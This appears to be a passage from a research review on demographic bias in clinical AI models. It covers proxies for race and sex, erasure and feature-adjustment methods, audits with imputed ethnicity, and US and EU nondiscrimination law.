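Erasure did not improve privacy. Askari and Golnari measured how well an attacker could tell whether a patient's images were in the training data. The attacker's AUC was 0.907 before erasure and 0.913 after it for RAD-DINO, and 0.698 and 0.700 for BiomedCLIP. Longer training and larger classifiers increased this leakage, but the amount of demographic information had almost no effect on it.

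In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), who are not the team that developed RIDDLE, linked chest X-rays from 60,518 patients to hospital records and examined 24 attributes, including 20 diagnoses. For each attribute separately, they removed the information a linear model could use to predict it, retrained the disease classifiers, and measured how far the classifiers' AUC fell.

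| Attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Loss in AUC for disease after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest of these attributes to predict and the least useful for detecting disease. An attribute's usefulness depended mainly on how closely it was associated with the disease in the data.

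Removing race also left the racial gap almost unchanged, at 0.070 instead of 0.071. Kim and colleagues defined this gap as the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among four racial groups. Part of the gap may be due to chance, because the highest and lowest of four estimates will differ even if the true values are equal, especially when some groups are small. Kim and colleagues also found that removing race lowered the disease AUC of CheXzero, the model that had larger gaps than the radiologists, by only 0.0013.

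Linear removal does not remove all information about sex and race. After Kim and colleagues applied it, a neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. The disease classifiers in this experiment were linear, so they could not use the remaining information directly, but a more complex classifier might.

### Fairness at new hospitals

Yang and colleagues tested whether reducing encoding also helps when a model is used at another hospital. They applied their Boston models to five other X-ray datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. A small fairness gap in Boston did not reliably predict a small gap elsewhere. The correlation between the two gaps was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs when patients were grouped by age, but −0.50 for detecting a collapsed lung when they were grouped by sex and race combined. It was negative for 5 of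 the 16 combinations of label and attribute.

Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps at the new hospitals, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, one that penalises a model for encoding the protected attribute gave the smallest average gap.

These averages cover 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute. Only one of the external datasets records race, so at most 8 of the 42 involve it, and the rest concern sex and age. The reported p-value for the comparison of selection rules, about 10⁻⁹³, makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A rank test on two sets of 42 results could not produce such a small value. The test appears to treat 1,000 random resamples of the same results as separate observations.

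### Changing a proxy and observing the output

Researchers can also test whether a model uses gender or ethnicity by changing only a proxy in the input, without examining the model's internal values. Zhang (2026) did this for emergency triage in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*.

The experiment used gpt-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, and 220 emergency visits from the Boston hospital. The model received a description of each patient's complaint and vital signs and scored the urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Zhang then added a sentence to the description about one of 32 characteristics that are not supposed to determine urgency, such as insurance, housing or how the patient arrived. Each sentence had two opposite versions, for example private insurance and no insurance.

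The two versions produced significantly different average scores for about three quarters of the characteristics. For some characteristics, both versions shifted the score in the same direction, so merely mentioning the subject affected the score.

This design can show that a change in wording changes the output, but it shows less clearly which part of the wording is responsible. In one version of the sentence about arrival, the patient came by private car after recognising the symptoms promptly. In the other, the patient came by ambulance after delays in finding transport. The difference in scores could come from the ambulance or from the delay.

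A proxy that affects a model's output creates a gap between groups only if its values differ between those groups. Zhang found that White patients in the Boston data were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients of similar urgency. The model treated ambulance arrival as a sign of greater urgency, so it might give White patients priority. Zhang inferred this racial gap from these two findings and did not measure it.

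The gap between groups could be small even if the effect on one patient is large. Suppose ambulance arrival lowers the score by 0.3 points, and 50 percent of White patients and 40 percent of Black patients arrive that way. The average scores would then differ by 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03 points.

Because the descriptions also stated each patient's race and gender, the experiment does not show how the model would respond to these proxies if a developer deleted both fields. Newer language models may also respond differently.

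### How far the image results apply to records

False labels and proxies should also interact this way in clinical records, because the effect does not depend on the type of data. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, a model can learn to miss it in that group too, to the extent that the remaining features reveal group membership. The closest example from real records is the simulation by Adam and colleagues, in which a model reproduced about a third of an artificial disparity in treatment.

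The size of the effect may differ between images and records, since images often reveal race better. Gichoya and colleagues predicted race from X-rays with AUCs above 0.9, while the AUC from the Boston measurements and notes was about 0.83. A model trained on records might therefore reproduce less of the label bias against an ethnic group, though some of the harm could spread to everyone else. For gender, the difference between images and records may be smaller if the records include pregnancies and sex-specific operations.

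Whether a model uses gender or ethnicity is also easier to investigate in tabular records than in images. Gichoya and colleagues could usually predict race from one ninth of an X-ray almost as well as from the whole image, so a researcher could not remove it by altering any single part. In a tabular record, a researcher can change the value in one named column and run the model again. If the clinical model is a logistic regression, its weights show directly which columns affect the output.

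Test-set resampling also applies to clinical records, which offer more characteristics on which to match patients. But many of these depend on doctors' decisions. If a hospital underdiagnoses heart failure in Black patients, matching on recorded heart failure would compare Black patients whose disease was obvious enough for doctors to notice with White patients whose disease may be milder. The gap measured after resampling could then be too large or too small, depending on how the model handles severe cases.

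## What can be done about a feature that acts as a proxy?

A developer who finds a proxy can correct the error behind it, remove the feature, transform it, remove the protected attribute from the model's internal values, or keep the feature and check the model's results for each group.

| Response | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the measurement or label | Evidence of what causes the error, and a better measurement | New equipment or data; old records may stay wrong |
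| Remove the feature | A comparison of the model with and without it | Medical information; other features may still reveal the attribute |
| Transform the feature | The protected attribute during training | Values that clinicians cannot interpret; combinations of features may still reveal the attribute |
| Remove the attribute from the internal values | The protected attribute during training, and control over how the model is built | Some accuracy; information may remain |
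| Keep the feature and audit the results | The protected attribute and reliable outcomes for enough patients | Continuing work; an audit finds a gap but does not close it |

### Correcting the measurement or the label

When a known error causes the difference between groups, the best response is to correct it, because that helps everyone who relies on the record. If a hospital replaces oximeters that read too high on darker skin, it also protects patients whom no model assesses. A developer can also correct a misleading outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues got a fairer selection of patients by changing what the algorithm predicted, without changing its features.

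Old records are harder to repair. The oximeter error depends on the device and on skin tone, and a dataset may contain neither. A developer could subtract a fixed amount from every Black patient's readings, but the model would then need ethnicity as an input, and Black patients with lighter skin would get readings that are too low.

### Removing the feature

The case for removal is strongest when a feature has little medical justification. The word "kosher" in a nursing note, for example, has no obvious use in predicting readmission. Removal is also easy to verify by checking that the column is gone. It can limit the damage from false labels too, as Ceccon and colleagues found when they removed the strongest proxies from census data.

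Vital signs are the clearest case for keeping a proxy. They reveal something about race, but clinicians need them to recognise that a patient is deteriorating. The SOFA score of organ failure is partly calculated from blood pressure and creatinine, so a model predicting the score without them would lack two of its components. Deleting these measurements would make the predictions worse for every group, and other features might still reveal race.

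Most features lie between these extremes. For those, a developer can train the model with and without the feature and compare the results for each group. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for race itself in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*. They used 376,211 emergency visits to the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV and trained neural networks to predict whether the patient would be admitted. The inputs were age, sex, vital signs, the nurse's urgency rating, the main complaint, and the time and mode of arrival. One version also received race. Both versions started from the same weights and received the data in the same order, and the researchers repeated the training 50 times, so chance differences in training are unlikely to explain the results.

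Adding race hardly changed overall performance. The AUC was 0.838 without it and 0.839 with it, and accuracy was 76.8 percent both times. The results for individual groups changed much more.

| Group | Visits that ended in admission | Admissions detected without race | Admissions detected with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Black | 28.6% | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | 48.9% | 38.9% |
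| Asian | 31.1% | 58.0% | 54.5% |
| Other | 30.4% | 58.4% | 55.2% |

The hospital had admitted Black and Hispanic patients less often than White patients. A model given a patient's race can use this difference to lower the predicted probability for Black and Hispanic patients, so that some of them fall below the cut-off. Licoppe and colleagues shuffled the race labels in a version of the data with groups of equal size before running the model, and the average shifts almost disappeared.

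They warn that a model with race may underestimate Black and Hispanic patients' need for admission. The evidence for this is mixed. Among the 25,073 visits by Black patients in the test data, the model with race missed about 735 more admissions than the model without race but wrongly predicted about 774 fewer, so its accuracy for this group was slightly higher. The study also measured need by doctors' admission decisions, so it cannot reveal label bias in those decisions.

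Leaving out race halved the gap but did not close it. The model with race detected a share of admissions that was 22 percentage points lower among Black patients than among White patients, and without race the difference was 11 points. Proxies may account for some of the remaining gap, but so may differences in age and complaints between the groups. Licoppe and colleagues did not remove any proxies, so their results cannot separate these explanations. The results do show that an input can add almost nothing to overall accuracy and still change which patients are flagged, which a developer who looked only at the AUC would have missed.

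### Transforming the feature

Instead of deleting a proxy, a developer can change its values so that they reveal less about the protected attribute. Sharma, whose test looks for a feature's most revealing region, also proposes a "feature adjuster" that adds a correction to each record:

adjusted value = original value + g(other features)

The function g is a small neural network or a set of decision trees. Training minimises

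M² + λ × (average squared correction)

where M approximates the highest share of group members in any region of the adjusted feature. The first term pushes the adjuster to break up regions where one group is concentrated, and the second keeps the corrections small. The user chooses λ. A low value allows larger corrections, which hide more but also distort more. The adjuster needs the protected attribute only during training.

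In an invented example, the adjuster might add 0.1 to a patient's creatinine value if the other features suggest that the patient is a woman, and subtract 0.1 if they suggest a man. Low values would then no longer belong mostly to women, but a patient with a high value for their gender would still tend to have a high adjusted value.

Sharma first tested the adjuster on synthetic data with one proxy and 20 other features. When the proxy was strong and useful for predicting the outcome, including it unchanged raised the AUC by 0.042 to 0.051 compared with removing it. The adjusted version kept 68 to 90 percent of this gain and lowered the highest group share enough for every proxy to pass Sharma's test.

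The second test used 2018 census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. Education was the proxy, because people in the census category "some other race" made up an unusually large share of those with the least schooling. The table gives the results for the neural network.

| Version of the education feature | Highest group share | Gain in AUC over removal |
|---|---|---|
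| Unchanged | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| Random noise added | 0.256 | 0.0011 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 0.140 | 0.0052 |
| Removed | 0.114 | 0 |

The adjuster kept 51 to 89 percent of the gain from the feature. It did far better than random noise, which destroyed most of the feature's usefulness before hiding much of the proxy information. But the full gain was only about 0.01, so removing the feature would have lost little. Nobody has published a test of the adjuster on clinical records.

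A flexible prediction model could also undo the adjuster's correction. The adjuster calculates the correction from the other features, which the prediction model receives too, so the model could learn to calculate the same correction, subtract it and recover the original value. All the features together therefore contain exactly as much information about the protected attribute as before, and an attribute classifier that used all of them could in principle do just as well. Sharma intends the method only for simple proxies. It would not offer much protection for a clinical record, which has many features and where much of the information comes from combinations of them.

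Clinicians would also find an adjusted value hard to use. If a warning shows a creatinine of 0.9 but the laboratory reported 0.8, a doctor cannot tell which number to act on.

### Removing the attribute from the model's internal values

A developer can also leave the features unchanged and alter what the model derives from them. Liao and Voldman developed a method for this, STEER, after finding that intensive care models encode gender and race. STEER divides a model's internal values into a sensitive and a non-sensitive part. The sensitive part is supposed to collect the information about gender, age or race, so that the developer can discard that part or replace it with noise.

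STEER is based on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a smaller set of numbers and learns to reconstruct the input from them. Let b be the sensitive part and z the non-sensitive part. Training has four aims:

1. Reconstruct the patient's measurements from b and z together.
2. Predict the protected attribute from b.
3. Make b and z statistically independent.
4. Predict the clinical outcome from z.

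The second aim draws information about the attribute into b, and the third is meant to keep that information out of z. A second network measures how far b and z are from independent by learning to distinguish pairs from the same patient from pairs that mix two patients. The harder these are to tell apart, the closer b and z are to being independent.

Liao and Voldman tested STEER on patients with sepsis by predicting their SOFA score a day ahead. The typical error without STEER was 1.69 points. The table shows the best setting when STEER separated one attribute at a time.

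| Attribute separated | Typical error in SOFA score | AUC from the sensitive part | AUC from the original measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.75 | 0.817 | 0.857 |
| Age (above or below 67) | 1.73 | 0.841 | 0.876 |
| Race (Black or White) | 1.76 | 0.755 | 0.833 |

The error rose by only 2 to 4 percent, which is close to the margin of uncertainty. Separating all three attributes at once raised the error more, to 1.90 at best and to 2.91 when training put the most weight on predicting the attributes.

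These results show that the clinical prediction still works after the separation, but not that the separation removes the sensitive information from the part the model keeps. The AUCs in the table are for the sensitive part, which the developer discards. That part predicts gender with an AUC of 0.817, but the non-sensitive part might predict it almost as well. To find out, a researcher would have to train new attribute classifiers on the non-sensitive part, and Liao and Voldman's main results do not include this test.

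The evaluation of Debias-CLR also omitted this test. The test is necessary because, in other attempts, neural networks could still predict sex and race from image summaries after linear erasure. Askari and Golnari's uncertain result for the racial gap suggests that even successful removal may not make a model fairer.

### Keeping the feature and auditing the results

If a feature is medically necessary, the developer can keep it and audit how the model performs for each group. The audit might compare the share of ill patients that the model detects among women and men, or among Black and White patients. Because it measures differences in performance whichever features cause them, it also captures the effects of complex proxies that nobody has identified.

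Auditors need the protected attribute, because they cannot calculate a detection rate for Black patients without knowing which patients are Black. If the hospital deleted gender and ethnicity from its database, they could not find unequal results between these groups. It is better to withhold these fields from the model and keep them, with restricted access, for auditors. Licoppe and colleagues likewise suggest that race may be more suitable for auditing than for prediction.

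An audit is less precise for small groups. If a model detects 30 of 50 ill patients in a group, the detection rate is 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Errors in the recorded diagnoses can also distort the results. If the audit finds a gap, the developer still has to work out the cause and choose one of the other responses, or collect better data.

### Audits with imputed ethnicity

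Many organisations do not have the data for an audit. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, report that US health plans and providers lack race and ethnicity for most of their members and patients, because collecting the data is expensive and people fear discrimination if they disclose it.

A common substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates ethnicity from surname and address. It multiplies each group's share of people with the surname by the proportion of that group living in the neighbourhood, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, 71 percent of people with the surname Smith are White and 23 percent are Black. If a neighbourhood has five times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its White population, the weights are 0.71 × 1 for White and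 0.23 × 5 for Black. Ignoring other groups, a Smith who lives there has a 62 percent probability of being Black.

Errors in these imputed labels distort the measured gap. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show that each imputed group mixes people from several real groups, so its result is a weighted average of the real groups' results. This pulls the estimates for minorities towards the majority's. But some patterns of error can make the gap look larger.

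An invented example shows both effects. A model detects disease in 80 percent of 900 ill White patients and 60 percent of 100 ill Black patients. Half of the Black patients live in poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods, where the model detects 50 percent of cases. The other half live in mixed neighbourhoods, where it detects 70 percent.

| Source of the labels | Detected, labelled White | Detected, labelled Black | Gap |
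|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' own reports | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Imputation that swaps 20 Black and 20 White patients at random | 80% | 64% | 16 points |
| Imputation that labels all patients in mixed neighbourhoods White | 79% | 50% | 29 points |

Xin and colleagues found both kinds of distortion when they linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums. Both the imputation errors and the premiums varied with the wealth and racial composition of the postal area. Clinical data could have the same problem, because neighbourhood affects both the imputed label and the patient's health. Imputing ethnicity from the medical record itself would be even riskier, because the same features could determine both the label and the clinical model's prediction.

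More data of the same kind does not solve this. Kallus, Mao and Zhou prove that when one dataset links neighbourhoods to predictions and another links neighbourhoods to ethnicity, the gap between groups generally cannot be determined exactly. Suppose a neighbourhood has 50 Black and 50 White patients and the model flags 50 of the 100. Anywhere from none to all of the flagged patients could be Black. If 90 of the 100 patients were Black, at least 40 of the 50 flagged patients would be too, so the model would flag between 44 and 56 percent of Black patients. Kallus and colleagues therefore calculate the full range of gaps that the data allow. A range that excludes zero is good evidence of a disparity. If it includes zero, the auditors need patients' own reports of their ethnicity, at least for a sample.

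### The objection to predicting gender

Predicting a person's gender raises an ethical problem as well as a statistical one. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that it is illegitimate because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. Misgendering directly harms transgender and nonbinary people, and predicting gender treats it as binary, fixed and visible from the outside. They therefore consider every prediction of gender illegitimate to some degree, however accurate it is.

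But a measurement can be valid even if the method is illegitimate in this sense. Dong and Wang reserve the word "imputation" for predictions that researchers use to audit an existing process and interpret only for whole groups. They argue that imputed labels can reveal discrimination against women, because a limited number of wrong labels need not hide a difference between large groups. But these labels cannot reveal discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people, whom they misrepresent or leave out. Dong and Wang would therefore allow imputation only if it helps fight discrimination in a way that other reasonable methods cannot and does as little harm as possible.

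Hospitals will rarely meet the first condition for gender, since they usually have at least an administrative entry. Testing for proxies is easier to defend than filling in blank fields, because the researcher needs only the classifier's overall performance and has no reason to store anyone's predicted gender. The objection is stronger if a hospital writes predictions into individual records, where staff may act on them.

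### What the law requires

In the United States, section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The regulation that implements it has a provision on "patient care decision support tools", which include clinical models as well as paper flowcharts. According to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the online edition of the federal rules, the text in force in July 2026 has three parts:

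- Hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations must not discriminate through the use of these tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that "measure" any of these characteristics.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The last two duties have applied since May 1, 2025. A kidney formula with a factor for race clearly falls under the duty to identify. It is doubtful that a postal code or an oxygen reading "measures" race, so the duty may not extend to most proxies. The general ban has no such limit and could apply to a tool that discriminates through a proxy.

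In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The ruling left the provision on decision support tools in place, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force. Enforcement is less certain, because a reorganisation and new priorities at the health department had made the department's intentions less clear, as the American College of Radiology noted before the 2025 deadline. The department has since stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI, the federal ban on racial discrimination in funded programmes, as KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains. Section 1557 relies on Title VI for its ban on racial discrimination and for enforcement, so the change could make it harder to challenge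 a tool that disadvantages an ethnic group without using ethnicity as an input.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for possible biases and to take appropriate measures against them. It also allows them to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. EU data protection law does not list gender as sensitive data, so an audit by gender does not need this permission, although the ordinary rules on personal data still apply. Papageorgiou argues that an inferred ethnicity is sensitive data even if it is wrong, so imputing ethnicity would not avoid the restrictions.

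The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others.

Neither the US regulation nor Article 10 sets a threshold for how well a feature may predict gender or ethnicity. No particular AUC or amount of mutual information makes a feature unlawful, and a low score does not exempt a model from the rules.
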